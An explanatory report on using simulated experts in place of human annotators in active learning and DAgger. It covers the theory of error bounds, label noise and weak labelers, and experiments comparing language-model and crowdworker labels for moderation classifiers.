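# Simulated Experts and Human Annotators in Active Learning and DAgger

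## How active learning and DAgger use an expert, and what can replace the person

Active learning and DAgger are methods of training a machine-learning model with an expert who answers questions during training. In ordinary supervised learning, people label a fixed set of examples before the model learns from them. In active learning, the model being trained (the learner) selects which examples the expert labels. In DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, the learner performs a task such as steering a car, and the expert supplies the right action for each situation the learner reached. Both methods focus the expert's effort where the learner is weak.

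Settles (2009), in *Active Learning Literature Survey*, wrote of queries to "an oracle (e.g., a human annotator)", and "oracle" is still a common word for whatever answers the learner. An oracle can be wrong, and it need not be a person. In much of the research, and in some finished systems, it is a program, or simulated expert.

### The active learning loop

Suppose a company runs an AI assistant and wants a classifier that sorts conversations into acceptable and harmful. It has a vast pool of unlabelled conversations and can pay people to read a few thousand. Choosing these at random would waste most of the money, because harm is rare. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes such a filter, built at OpenAI. Among sampled user prompts, 0.04% included self-harm and 0.017% included hateful threats. At those rates,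 5,000 random prompts would include about two that concern self-harm and one that contains a hateful threat.

Active learning replaces the random draw with a selection rule. A common one is uncertainty sampling, which Lewis and Gale (1994), in *A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers*, set out for news texts. Applied to the conversations, it runs as follows:

1. A small labelled set, the seed, trains a first classifier.
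2. The classifier gives every conversation in the pool a probability of being harmful.
3. The rule picks the few conversations whose probability lies nearest to 0.5, where the classifier is least sure.
4. The oracle labels them.
5. A new classifier trains on all the labels gathered so far, and the loop goes back to step 2 until the budget runs out or the classifier is good enough.

Lewis and Gale tried this on 319,463 newswire headlines and ten categories, the rarest of which covered about 7 headlines in 10,000. Each run began with three positive examples and added four labels in each of 249 rounds, for a total of 999. The rule cut the number of labels needed to reach a given quality by a factor of up to 500.

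Uncertainty sampling finds only items the learner doubts. A harmful conversation that the classifier confidently scores as harmless never comes up for labelling, and Lewis and Gale acknowledged that a single classifier tends to underestimate its own uncertainty. Markov and colleagues lessened this risk by selecting items in three ways in parallel: at random, from those with a high score for some kind of harm, and by uncertainty. Active learning brought in up to 22 times as many harmful examples of the rare kinds.

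Romberg, Schröder and colleagues (2025) surveyed 144 people who work on language processing for *Reassessing Active Learning Adoption in Contemporary NLP*. Uncertainty sampling was the dominant rule in the 33 recent projects with human annotators, and users of active learning reported hard annotation cases more than any other obstacle. Uncertainty sampling picks items that are hard for the classifier, and *On the Limitations of Simulating Active Learning* (Margatina and Aletras, 2023) noted that such items are often hard for people too. The oracle therefore tends to get harder questions than the pool as a whole would provide.

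### Behaviour cloning and DAgger

The label on one conversation doesn't affect what the next user types, but in tasks such as driving, each action changes the situation that the next action has to deal with. The simplest way to learn such a task from an expert is behaviour cloning, which means recording what the expert saw and did, then training a model by supervised learning to predict the action from the situation.

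The recordings cover only the situations that a competent expert gets into. A clone that makes a small mistake ends up in a slightly unfamiliar situation, where it is more likely to make another, and in the worst case the number of mistakes grows with the square of the task's length. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, who introduced DAgger in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010), saw this in the video game *Super Mario Bros.* Their expert always jumped over obstacles from a distance. The clone often ran up against one and got stuck, because no recording showed a way out, and more recordings of the expert did not help.

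DAgger adds the missing situations to the training data. In the first round, the expert acts and the learner trains on the record, as in behaviour cloning. In each later round, the learner acts, and the expert gives the action it would have taken in every situation the learner reached. The learner then retrains on these new situation-action pairs together with all the earlier ones. At the end, DAgger keeps the version of the learner that does best on validation.

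The expert can also share control while the data come in. In round *i* the policy that acts is

π_i = β_i π* + (1 − β_i) π̂_i

where π* is the expert, π̂_i is the current learner and β_i is the probability that the expert takes any given step. β usually starts at 1 and falls towards 0. Whichever of them acts, the label comes from the expert. The reason for sharing is practical: an early learner blunders into situations that a better one will never see, and labels spent there do little good. The gain can be small. In the Mario experiment, halving β each round gave an average distance of 3,030 per stage, against 2,980 when the expert gave up control after the first round, on stages some 4,200 to 4,300 long.

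Ross and colleagues also trained a learner to steer in a kart-racing game, this time with a human expert. After 15 rounds the learner no longer fell off the track, while a learner trained only on demonstrations did not improve with more laps. Each round took about 1,000 labelled images, so the expert supplied about 15,000 steering values for one track in one game, most of them for images recorded while the learner was driving.

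### Four replacements for the person

Programs can supply that many labels without tiring, and the first DAgger paper used them in its other two experiments. A planning algorithm served as the expert for Mario, and stored correct letters served as the expert for a handwriting task. The simulated experts used since then fall into four somewhat overlapping kinds, which differ mainly in the information their answers are based on.

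A scripted expert takes its answers from something already fixed, such as a stored label or a reward function (the formula that scores behaviour in a simulated task). Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, built scripted teachers for experiments in which the oracle compares two clips of the learner's behaviour. The basic version adds up the reward in each clip and prefers the higher total. It applies the exact standard, which a human judge of good walking or good driving doesn't have, but a person can notice when the standard fails to capture what was intended. The "teacher" in Lewis and Gale's experiment was also scripted. It assigned a headline to the category "bonds" if those letters appeared in the newswire's keyword, so it included an obituary of the ornithologist James Bond, a mistake a human reader would probably not have made.

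Some planners and policies used as experts have information that the learner will never have. The Mario planner read the game's internal state and simulated the exact consequences of future actions, while the learner had only features of the screen. In *VIRAL* (2025), a controller with full data on a simulated scene taught a humanoid robot that has to rely on its camera and its sense of its own posture. Such an expert gives very good actions, but some of them make no sense without the hidden information. *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (2020) gives a small example. An agent starts at the centre of a row of cells numbered from −N to N, with a goal at one end. The teacher knows which end and walks straight there. The student can see only *i* cells in each direction. Since half the teacher's labels are left and half are right, the student learns to move left or right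 at random, with equal probability, until it can see an end. With N = 10 and *i* = 2, that takes 64 steps on average. A person with the same short view would walk eight steps one way and turn back if the goal was not there.

Every label in this example is correct, but the student still learns a bad policy. *Teacher-Student Representational Alignment for Reinforcement Learning-Driven Imitation Learning* (2026) describes the resulting gap between teacher and student as irreducible. Designers can narrow it by giving the student more information. *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter* (2026), for instance, gives a robot its past observations and a plan computed before it starts to move.

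A learned stand-in is a model trained by supervised learning on labels from people, or from whatever replaces them in an experiment. In *Learning by Cheating*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2019) recorded 100 drives, about four hours in total, by a hand-crafted autopilot in a driving simulator, and trained a clone to imitate them. The recordings covered only the situations the autopilot had met, but the clone could produce an action for any situation, so it could serve as the oracle for DAgger training of a second driver that had only a camera. That driver completed every task in the simulator's original benchmark. It helped that the clone had a map with the true position of every car and pedestrian, which also makes it an expert with hidden information. It also helped that the researchers shifted and rotated that map during training, which gave the clone practice in getting back onto the road.

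Without such help, a model trained to stand in for the expert can draw on little beyond its training labels, whereas a person who meets an unfamiliar case can consult the rules, ask a colleague or decline to answer. The reward models common in preference-based training are also learned stand-ins. In the procedure Lee and colleagues describe, a model is fitted to the teacher's choices between clips by supervised learning, then scores all the behaviour the teacher never looked at.

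A teacher model is a stronger model, now usually a language model, whose outputs serve as labels. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) applied DAgger to small language models that repair software over many turns. At every turn, a 30-billion-parameter coding model supplied the action it would have taken, and that action was carried out with probability β. After training, students of 4 and 8 billion parameters solved 27.3% and 29.8% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues, beating the strongest rival training method by 3.9 and 3.6 percentage points.

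A teacher model draws on more text than any annotator could read, but its only information about what the labels mean in a particular project is what someone writes into its prompt. At OpenAI, Markov and colleagues held regular sessions on ambiguous cases and on disagreements between annotators and auditors, then revised the instructions. *LAUD* (2025), a system that combines language models with active learning, accepts a person as the oracle where the labels have to be precise and a language model where some noise is tolerable. The same oracle also helps to grade the finished classifier. If a language model does both jobs, its consistent mistakes will enter the training data and then go undetected in the test.

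### Testing a method and training a system

Simulated experts serve two purposes. The first is to find out which training method works best before paying people to take part. Researchers take a dataset that people have already labelled, hide the labels, and reveal each one when the learner requests it. They don't deploy the resulting classifier. The second purpose is to train a system that will be deployed. The robot in *VIRAL* went from simulation to walking and carrying objects in the real world with no further tuning, and it kept any faults it had learned from its teacher.

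A simulated expert used for rehearsal should make errors as people do, but there is no reason to add errors when the labels are for a product. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) built a simulator to rehearse methods that train chat models on human preferences, and stated that the aim was "not to train a good model with simulated data". They first tried a single prompt to GPT-4, an OpenAI language model. It agreed with human annotators about as often as the annotators agreed with one another (65% against 66%), but it failed to reproduce what happens with real annotators, above all over-optimisation, in which further training raises a proxy's score while the real quality falls. They then combined 13 differently built simulated annotators and reversed a quarter of the answers at random, which worked better for rehearsal.

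Simulations can also misrepresent how well a method works. *Preference Transformer* (2023) reports that older methods did better with scripted teachers than with people on some easy movement tasks. In *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023), one method did much worse with the scripted teacher than with people. Margatina and Aletras argue that simulation could likewise make active learning look either worse or better than it is. Published datasets are often so clean and uniform that a random sample does nearly as well as a chosen one, which hides the benefit of choosing. But experimenters also tend to start from a seed with balanced classes, which nobody can do with raw data. Margatina and Aletras hypothesize that the first effect is probably larger. They add that the stakes are higher than in most method comparisons, because a team that can retrain a poor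 model still cannot recover the annotation budget it has spent.

A successful rehearsal is weak evidence for the second purpose. *AlpacaFarm* succeeds if it ranks training methods in the same order as human feedback would, and it could do that even if many individual labels were wrong.

### Rare cases and novel cases

The company with the AI assistant has the second purpose in mind. Suppose it has gathered careful human labels on some months of conversations, trained a supervised model on them, and now uses this learned stand-in to answer the new classifier's queries. Most conversations are of familiar kinds. A few contain hateful threats, which are rare cases because they seldom occur but the training data include a handful. A few others are novel cases, which are wholly absent from the training data, such as a type of fraud that nobody had attempted when the annotators did their work. The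 stand-in can draw on a few examples to label the threats, but it labels the fraud without any directly relevant examples.

Its overall accuracy would give the company almost no warning. A program that marked every prompt as free of self-harm would be right 99.96% of the time on the traffic that Markov and colleagues sampled. They found random audits of their human annotators uninformative for the same reason, so they checked each category separately, using ten items that the annotators had marked as harmful and ten that the model scored above 50%. Trained models can also give wrong labels with high confidence. Early versions of the OpenAI filter, for example, classed the phrase "black women" on its own as hateful. This error is systematic, meaning it recurs on the same kind of item. Random errors vary from item to item and tend to average out as labels accumulate, but collecting more labels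 from the same source only repeats a systematic error.

The way the learner gets its labels makes the problem worse. Uncertainty sampling sends the oracle the conversations that the classifier is unsure about, and DAgger sends it the situations that follow from the learner's own mistakes. If the learner and the stand-in were trained on similar data, the cases that are hard for the learner are likely to be unfamiliar to the stand-in. The stand-in therefore has to be reliable on the cases for which the learner needs an expert, and its record on ordinary traffic doesn't establish that it is.

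## What the theory guarantees when the expert is itself a model

The paper that introduced DAgger also proved a limit on how much worse the learner can do than its expert. The proof does not require the expert to be human or correct. If a learned model provides the labels in place of a person, the proof guarantees that the learner will do nearly as well as that model. Comparing the learner with a person also requires knowing how often the model and the person disagree in the situations the learner gets into.

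### The guarantee for DAgger

Take a task of T steps, such as a drive in which the car picks a steering angle T times. Each step costs between 0 and 1, and J is the total cost that a policy can expect over the whole task. Suppose a behaviour clone differs from its expert in a fraction ε of the situations that the expert encounters. For such a clone, Ross and colleagues give the limit

J(clone) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

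The clone can make its first mistake at any of the T steps, which gives one factor of T. Every later step may then go wrong, which gives the other. On some tasks the extra loss does grow as T².

For a learner trained with DAgger, ε is the rate of disagreement in learner-visited states. The limit also involves u, the largest extra cost that one deviation can cause if the expert takes over straight afterwards:

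J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + uTε

The proof starts with the expert performing the whole task and hands the steps over to the learner one at a time, beginning with the first. Each handover adds at most u, and only if the learner would act differently from the expert at that step. The T handovers together add at most uTε.

With T = 50, ε = 0.01 and u = 1, the extra cost is at most 25 for behaviour cloning and 0.5 for DAgger. The improvement depends on u. If the expert can steer back onto the road within a few steps of any swerve, u stays small however long the drive is. If one wrong turn sends the car over a cliff, u can be as large as T, and DAgger's guarantee is no better than behaviour cloning's.

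DAgger finds a policy that meets this limit, to within a constant, after a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT. The proof assumes that each round has unlimited data, that the expert's share of control falls fast enough, and that the training loss is strongly convex (bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point) and never smaller than the rate of disagreement. The term ε is the loss of the learner's best available policy on the data from all rounds combined, so some available policy must be able to match the expert. In the earlier example of the teacher who knows which end of the row holds the goal, no available policy can match the teacher, and further rounds don't help.

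Li and Zhang (2022), in *On Efficient Online Imitation Learning via Classification*, give this mismatch between expert and learner a separate term. They also show why the convexity assumption matters by constructing tasks where, without it, a learner that picks one policy per round from a fixed set never closes the gap to the best policy in that set. They fix this by drawing a policy from the set afresh at every step.

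The contrast between T² and T also does not always hold. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) analyses clones trained with the logarithmic loss, which penalises a clone for giving the expert's action a low probability. The clone's shortfall relative to the expert grows only in proportion to T if the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, the clone uses one set of parameters for all steps, and the clone's model class can represent the expert exactly. Under those conditions, no interactive method can do better without further assumptions. A learner with the same architecture and inputs as a model serving as its expert can represent that model exactly, so plain cloning may copy it about as efficiently as DAgger would. An expert with information hidden from the learner, such as the teacher in the row of cells, does not meet the condition of exact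 representation.

### The extra term for a stand-in

All these results compare the learner with whichever expert gave the labels. To compare it with a person instead, suppose that in learner-visited states

- the learner and the stand-in disagree at rate ε, and
- the stand-in and the person disagree at rate δ.

Whenever the learner and the person disagree, at least one of those two disagreements must have occurred. The learner and the person therefore disagree at a rate of at most ε + δ. The handover argument works for any expert, whether or not that expert supplied the labels, so it works with the person in that role:

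J(learner) ≤ J(person) + uT(ε + δ)

Here u is the largest extra cost of one deviation if the person takes over afterwards.

More labels from the stand-in can reduce ε, because the learner gets better at copying it, but they don't change δ. With T = 50, u = 1 and ε = 0.01, the limit on the extra cost is 1.5 if δ is 0.02 and 8 if δ is 0.15. In the second case, halving ε with more labels would lower the limit only from 8 to 7.75, and even a learner that copied the stand-in perfectly would have a limit of 7.5. At that point, the only labels worth collecting are those that improve the stand-in or bypass it.

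These numbers are upper bounds, and the actual extra cost may be much lower. The two kinds of disagreement can cancel out. If there are only two possible actions and the learner departs from the stand-in exactly where the stand-in disagrees with the person, the learner agrees with the person. The calculation also assigns every disagreement u, the cost of the worst possible deviation, although most deviations on a road are harmless. Finally, some disagreements are the person's mistakes. A stand-in trained on many people's labels may be more consistent than any one of them, and the learner's cost could then be lower than the person's.

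The ceiling holds only if δ is measured in the situations the learner gets into. A team would normally test a stand-in on held-out recordings of the person, which show the situations the person got into. If the stand-in is itself a behaviour clone, it may agree with the person 98% of the time on ordinary driving and far less often when the car is half off the road. A δ of 0.02 from the held-out recordings would then give a supposed limit of 1.5 that the learner could exceed. The correct δ also changes during training, since each new version of the learner gets into different situations.

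For a single label, such as the verdict on one conversation, T is 1 and the result reduces to addition. If a classifier disagrees with the stand-in on 1% of conversations, and the stand-in disagrees with careful annotators on 2%, then the classifier disagrees with the annotators on at most 3%. All three figures have to refer to the same mix of conversations, and active learning changes that mix.

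### How selection concentrates the stand-in's errors

Return to the company that uses a stand-in to label conversations for a new classifier. Suppose that 1% of conversations are rare cases, and that the stand-in errs on 2% of common conversations and 30% of rare ones. These figures are invented, but the arithmetic holds for any like them. On ordinary traffic the stand-in's error rate is

0.99 × 2% + 0.01 × 30% = 2.28%

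Uncertainty sampling then picks a batch for labelling. Because the classifier is unsure about rare cases, half the batch consists of them, and the error rate in the batch is

0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 30% = 16%

The stand-in has not changed, and it would still score 97.7% accuracy in a test on ordinary traffic. It would give about 23 wrong labels in 1,000 conversations chosen at random, 3 of them on rare cases, but it gives 160 in 1,000 conversations chosen by uncertainty, 150 of them on rare cases. This increase is about as large as the one from 0.02 to 0.15 in the driving example.

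The calculation assumes that selection does not change the stand-in's error rate on each kind of conversation. If the selection rule also favours harder examples within each kind, the batch's error rate would probably be even higher. Errors on a new kind of conversation can have little effect on the overall rate. If a new fraud makes up one conversation in 1,000 and the stand-in mislabels every instance, its overall error rate rises by only a tenth of a percentage point. In a batch where that fraud makes up a tenth of the items, the same mistakes account for ten percentage points of the error rate.

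In *Improved Adaptive Algorithm for Scalable Active Learning with Weak Labeler*, Chen, Sankararaman and colleagues (2022) also evaluate a cheap labeller only on the items that the learner might still query, and they repeat the evaluation at every stage of training. The company could do something similar by having people relabel a random sample of the queried conversations. In a sample of 200, they would find about 32 errors, compared with 4 or 5 in 200 conversations from general traffic.

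The simulated expert mislabels 30% of rare conversations with or without active learning. Active learning raises the number of rare conversations in 1,000 labeled examples from about 10 to 500, of which 350 have the right label. Whether this helps the classifier overall depends on how the 150 errors are distributed.

### Random and systematic error

Suppose first that the stand-in's errors on rare cases are random, so that it has a 30% chance of mislabeling any threat or harmless look-alike. About 70% of the labels on each type of threat are then right, and a classifier trained on enough of them does best by following the majority, which gives the right answer. Now suppose that the error rate is still 30%, but the 150 errors are all on threats phrased as jokes, which the stand-in always marks as harmless. Every label on these threats is wrong, and a classifier that fits the labels well will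 reproduce the mistake.

In *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*, Im and Grigas (2023) classify labeling errors by what the probability of a wrong label depends on.

| The chance of a wrong label depends on | Example | Can more labels overcome it? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | One label in ten flips at random | Yes |
| The true label | One harmful conversation in five passes as harmless, whatever its content | Yes, after a correction for the error rates |
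| The item | Long conversations get wrong labels more often, equally in both directions | Yes, if most labels on every item are right |
| Both | Threats phrased as jokes pass as harmless | Not in general |

When label errors are purely random, the classifier that makes the fewest mistakes against the noisy labels also makes the fewest against the true ones. *Label Noise* (2024) calls this property immunity. But *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) cites a 2008 result by Long and Servedio showing that such errors can reduce a linear classifier to something close to guessing if it is trained on one of the common convex losses. Whether random errors average out therefore depends on the training method as well as the number of labels.

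Im and Grigas prove that some damage can be permanent when the errors depend on both the item and its true label. Suppose the two error rates, harmful-to-harmless and harmless-to-harmful, sum to at most ρ on any one item. For any learning method, there is a problem on which its error rate exceeds the best possible one by at least ρ/16 on average, however many labels it has. With enough labels, ordinary training has an excess error of at most a constant times ρ, so cleverer ways of processing the same labels cannot do fundamentally better without further assumptions.

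The proof compares two possible worlds that produce identical data. Suppose ρ = 0.4 and consider an ambiguous type of message. In one world, careful readers would call it harmful 62.5% of the time, and the labeller marks a fifth of the harmful ones as harmless. In the other, careful readers would call it harmful 37.5% of the time, and the labeller marks a fifth of the harmless ones as harmful. In both worlds, exactly half of the labels are "harmful". The best verdict on this type of message differs between the two worlds, but the learner could not determine which world it is in from even a million of this labeller's labels, whereas a modest number from careful readers would be enough.

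The theorem assumes that ρ is below 1, so that no item is certain to get the wrong label. A deterministic model breaks this assumption on every input it gets wrong. Querying it again returns the same wrong label, whereas a second annotator might well disagree with the first. The model's errors can still act like random ones if they follow no pattern the learner can pick up. That is less likely when the learner and the expert model have similar architectures and training data, because they can then usually represent the same patterns. The experiments described later address how much error students inherit in practice.

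Random error in the expert also gives a new reason to prefer interaction in DAgger. *Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression* (Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues, 2023) studies an expert whose answers vary at random around a best action. With only recorded demonstrations, a learner may need a number of examples that grows exponentially with the length of the task. A learner that can query the expert during the task avoids this exponential growth and comes close to the policy that always takes the expert's most likely action. The number of queries depends on the expert's margin, the gap in probability between its most likely action and the next. Margins count in full against the learner only along the path that the noise-free expert would take, even if the learner visits other states.

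A confident simulated expert with a systematic error easily satisfies the margin condition, because it gives its most likely action a much higher probability than the others. The learner then converges quickly on the wrong action.

### Learning where the cheap labels are wrong

If the stand-in's errors follow a pattern, a second model may be able to learn it and send the items likely to be mislabeled to a person. *Active Learning from Weak and Strong Labelers* (Zhang and Chaudhuri, 2015) shows when this can be done without harming the final classifier. In its example, a physician's labels are expensive and define the right answer, while a medical resident's are cheap and sometimes wrong. The second model, called a "difference classifier", predicts where the two would disagree.

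The obvious version of the idea fails. If the difference classifier predicts agreement on an item where the two in fact disagree, the resident's wrong label enters the training set and nobody checks it. These misses are systematic errors, so they bias the final classifier. A false alarm only wastes some of the physician's time. Zhang and Chaudhuri therefore put a hard limit on the rate of misses and, within that limit, make the number of alarms as small as possible. The algorithm runs in stages:

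1. It keeps track of all the classifiers that are still plausible given the labels so far. If they all agree on an item, the item takes that label and nobody has to be asked.
2. From the items on which they disagree, it draws a random sample and gets labels from both the physician and the resident.
3. It trains the difference classifier on this sample.
4. For further contested items, it asks the physician if the difference classifier predicts a disagreement, and the resident otherwise.
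5. It discards the classifiers that no longer fit, halves the error it will tolerate, and starts the next stage with a new difference classifier.

Training the difference classifier only on contested items saves many of the physician's labels, since the resident's mistakes elsewhere do no harm. With high probability, the final classifier's error rate, measured against the physician's labels, exceeds that of the best classifier in its class by at most a tolerance chosen in advance. When even the best classifier makes some errors, the difference classifier adds relatively few labels to the total, because the number it needs grows in proportion to the inverse of the tolerance, while the number needed for the main task grows with the inverse squared.

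The guarantee requires that the physician is available throughout and is treated as correct by definition, that all items come from one fixed distribution, and that the set of possible difference classifiers includes one that misses few disagreements. A classifier that always predicts disagreement trivially satisfies the last condition, but it sends every contested item to the physician. Saving labels also requires a classifier that can safely predict agreement on a good share of the contested items.

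If the resident is reliable on clear cases but wrong near the boundary between the classes, the method saves labels early on but almost none later, when only boundary cases remain. Zhang and Chaudhuri suggest using only the physician's labels at that point. They also note that the method does poorly if the resident's errors are random, because then there is no region of disagreement to learn.

A rare case can fit within these conditions if the random sample in step 2 includes enough examples of it, but the tolerance still has to be strict. Hateful threats made up 0.017% of the prompts sampled at OpenAI, so a classifier whose error rate is within one percentage point of the best possible could get every one of them wrong. Ruling this out would require a tolerance nearly sixty times smaller, and the number of labels the theorem requires would grow accordingly.

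A novel case violates the assumption that the distribution is fixed. If a new type of fraud appears after the difference classifier was trained, neither labeller saw an example of it in step 2. The difference classifier may predict agreement because the fraud looks like an ordinary customer enquiry, and the case then goes to the stand-in, which has never seen this fraud either. The theorem still holds, but it concerns average error over the old mix of conversations, which did not include this fraud. A new stage would help only if its random sample were large enough to include some of the fraud.

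Chen and colleagues point out that a suitable difference classifier may not exist, or may be too complex to learn from a small number of labels. They instead correct the stand-in's labels statistically. Suppose the stand-in labels 1,000 contested conversations and a person labels 100 of them, chosen at random. A candidate classifier disagrees with the stand-in on 50 of the 1,000. On the 100 the person checked, it makes three more mistakes when judged by the person's labels than by the stand-in's. Each checked conversation represents ten, so the estimate of the classifier's errors rises by 30, from 50 to 80. This estimate is right on average, whatever pattern the stand-in's errors follow. Even with a thoroughly misleading stand-in, the number of human labels needed is of the same order as with no stand-in.

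The analysis requires the stand-in's error rate to vary relatively little among the contested items, but in the company's case the rate is 15 times as high on rare conversations as on common ones. A random check of 100 items will also usually miss something that occurs once in 1,000. Later work on dividing labeling between models and people faces the same difficulty.

### What outcomes add to the expert's answers

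In tasks with several steps, the consequences of an action are another source of information. DAgger does not use them and counts every disagreement with the expert equally. Ross and Bagnell (2014), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, illustrate the danger with a car near the edge of a cliff. Once the car has gone over, the expert's advice is to go straight, which is very easy to imitate, so a learner that drives off at once can agree with the expert at nearly every step.

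Their method, AggreVaTe, tests actions instead of asking the expert what to do. The learner drives up to a randomly chosen moment and tries an action. The expert then takes over and drives to the end, and the algorithm records the total cost from that moment on, known as the cost-to-go. The learner trains on these records to choose actions with a low cost-to-go. In Li and Zhang's framework, a DAgger label assigns the largest possible cost to any departure from the expert's action, while AggreVaTe assigns an estimate of the departure's actual cost. This estimate is more informative, but in the basic version each run of the task gives only one training example, while DAgger gets one from every step. A program that can take over a simulated car thousands of times is much better suited to this than a person.

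Learning from outcomes partly protects a learner from a fallible stand-in's mistakes, because a crash is recorded as a crash even if the stand-in recommended the action that led to it. The protection is only partial because the cost-to-go describes what happens when the expert takes over, and the learner may not be able to drive as well. Ross and Bagnell give the example of a short road between two cliffs and a longer, safe one. The expert drives the short road without trouble, so it looks better in the records, and the learner takes it and falls off. A weak stand-in can distort the records in the opposite direction. If it cannot recover from a skid that a person would easily control, every action that risks a skid looks worse than it would with a person driving.

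The method also requires a trustworthy measure of cost, which is available for a simulated car or a program that must pass a set of tests. In their work on software repair, Li and colleagues tried a variant in the style of AggreVaTe, in which the student began each task and the teacher finished it. However, they trained the student to copy the teacher's actions, all with equal weight, so the training did not use the cost-to-go. For the moderation company, little that happens after a label is assigned would reliably show whether it was right.

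Outcomes also let the learner do better than its expert. *Active Policy Improvement from Multiple Black-box Oracles* (Liu, Yoneda and colleagues, 2023) describes the simplest case. In each situation, the learner picks the action with the highest expected total reward, assuming that the expert takes over one step later. The resulting policy is at least as good as the expert in every situation. This method requires knowing how well the expert would do from each situation, which in practice the learner has to estimate from trials.

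With several imperfect experts, the learner can compare them in each situation. *MAMBA*, the algorithm in *Policy Improvement via Imitation of Multiple Oracles* (2020), starts from the value of whichever expert would do best from the current situation and improves on it by looking one step ahead. If one expert drives well in town and another on motorways, the learner can use both. *MAMBA* chooses at random which expert to try. Liu and colleagues instead favour experts that look promising or have had few trials, and their version learned faster on simulated control tasks.

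Sekhari and colleagues point out that *MAMBA* relies on a strong assumption, that in every situation at least one expert could achieve a good result by taking over until the end. *Blending Imitation and Reinforcement Learning for Robust Policy Improvement* (2023) finds both *MAMBA* and its successor unreliable when all the experts are poor, and extends the set of experts so that the learner can keep improving from its own experience. A team that trains five simulated experts on the same human labels is likely to need a similar method for cases that are new to all five.

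## Experiments that compare human and simulated labels for text and preferences

The limits in the previous section depend on how often a simulated expert disagrees with a person, which has to be measured. Researchers who collect both kinds of label usually compare them in one of three ways. Label agreement is the share of items on which both sources give the same answer. Downstream performance is how well a learner does after training on each source. A method ranking is the order of training methods from best to worst when people, or programs, provide the labels. These comparisons can lead to different conclusions. In one experiment described below, the simulated annotators that agreed with people less often better predicted which training method would work best with people.

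### Hostile comments on TikTok

*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2026) uses human and language-model labels in the same active learning loop. The task was to decide whether a German TikTok comment is hostile to immigrants as a group. Criticism of immigration policy does not count as hostility, but the two are hard to tell apart.

The comments came from the accounts of six German political parties. After cleaning, 277,902 remained, and a language model, Llama 3.3, picked out the 25,974 that concerned immigration. Six crowdworkers labelled 5,000 of these. Three to six workers labelled each of 1,200 comments, and the majority label became the standard for evaluation. The other 3,800 got one label each and were used for training. Two language models, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and the open-weight Qwen3.5, labelled the whole pool.

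The seven labelling conditions were:

- 530 labels from people or from a model, on comments chosen by active learning (two conditions)
- 530 labels from people or from a model, on comments chosen at random (two conditions)
- all 3,800 training comments, with labels from people or from a model (two conditions)
- 24,774 model labels, which is the whole pool minus the evaluation comments

In each condition, four small text classifiers, known as encoders, were each trained ten times with different random seeds. They were scored by macro-F1, which is 1 for a perfect classifier. For one class, F1 combines the share of comments the classifier assigns to the class that belong there with the share of the class that it finds. Macro-F1 averages this over both classes, so the smaller, hostile class counts as much as the larger one.

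| Training labels | Approximate cost | german-bert | ModernGBERT | gbert-base | xlm-r-base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,800 from people | $316 | 0.740 | 0.726 | 0.735 | 0.725 |
| 3,800 from GPT-5.2 | $4 | 0.736 | 0.760 | 0.736 | 0.724 |
| 24,774 from GPT-5.2 | $29 | 0.718 | 0.771 | 0.759 | 0.752 |
| 24,774 from Qwen3.5 | $73 | 0.739 | 0.748 | 0.724 | 0.730 |
| 530 from people, actively chosen | $44 | 0.714 | 0.703 | 0.706 | 0.704 |
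| 530 from people, random | $44 | 0.695 | 0.677 | 0.690 | 0.702 |

With equal numbers of labels, three encoders did about as well when trained on GPT-5.2's labels as on human labels, and one did better. When GPT-5.2 labeled the whole pool, three encoders did better than with human labels, at roughly a tenth of the cost, but the extra labels made german-bert worse. The average lead over human labels across all four encoders was 0.019, and the standard deviation between runs was 0.053. The evidence that GPT-5.2's labels are as good as human labels is therefore stronger than the evidence that they are better.

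The human labels in this comparison were also fairly rough. Of all the comments they labelled, individual crowdworkers called between 17.5% and 36.9% hostile, and each training label came from only one crowdworker. Labels from annotators who discussed difficult cases, as OpenAI's annotators did, might have produced a better classifier.

#### One question or two

The crowdworkers answered two questions about each comment: whether it refers to immigrants or immigration, and whether it portrays these groups negatively. A comment counted as hostile only if both answers were yes. Hakimi and colleagues chose this format after a pilot in which ten people answered a single question and agreed only slightly more than expected by chance (a kappa of 0.175, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement).

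In an earlier version of the paper, GPT-5.2 answered the single question, and its labels trained worse classifiers than the same number of human labels, by 0.016 to 0.035. Those classifiers also flagged too many comments. In the latest version, the models answer the same two questions as the people, and GPT-5.2's labels train classifiers almost as good as those trained on the same number of human labels. On the 5,000 comments that both labelled, people called 22.8% hostile, while GPT-5.2 called 40.0% hostile with one question and 28.1% with two. Its agreement with people rose from 76.0% to 82.6%. The revised prompt made less difference with the whole pool, where the two sets of labels trained classifiers within 0.021 of each other.

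Splitting the question may have helped, but so may the other changes to the prompt. The single-question prompt listed opposition to immigration policies as a sign of anti-immigrant sentiment, which is the confusion the researchers wanted to avoid. The two-question prompt included the guidelines written for the crowdworkers and asked for a one-sentence reason with each answer.

#### Active selection against random sampling

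Hakimi and colleagues began active learning with 30 labelled comments and added 50 in each of ten rounds. They tried four selection rules, and none reliably beat random sampling. With human labels, the best rule, uncertainty sampling, finished ahead of random sampling on all four encoders, by 0.002 to 0.026. With GPT-5.2's labels, uncertainty sampling finished ahead on two encoders, level on one and 0.026 behind on the last. This pattern would be expected if a model made more errors than people on uncertain comments, but differences this small could easily be chance.

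Active learning had little room to help because hostile comments were already common in the pool. By GPT-5.2's labels, they made up 22% of the filtered pool and, assuming the Llama filter missed few of them, about 2% of the cleaned corpus. Lewis and Gale's large savings came from far rarer categories. The filter also limits what the experiment can show about unusual cases. If Llama did not recognise a coded insult as being about immigrants, neither the people nor the other models saw it, and it is missing from the test set too.

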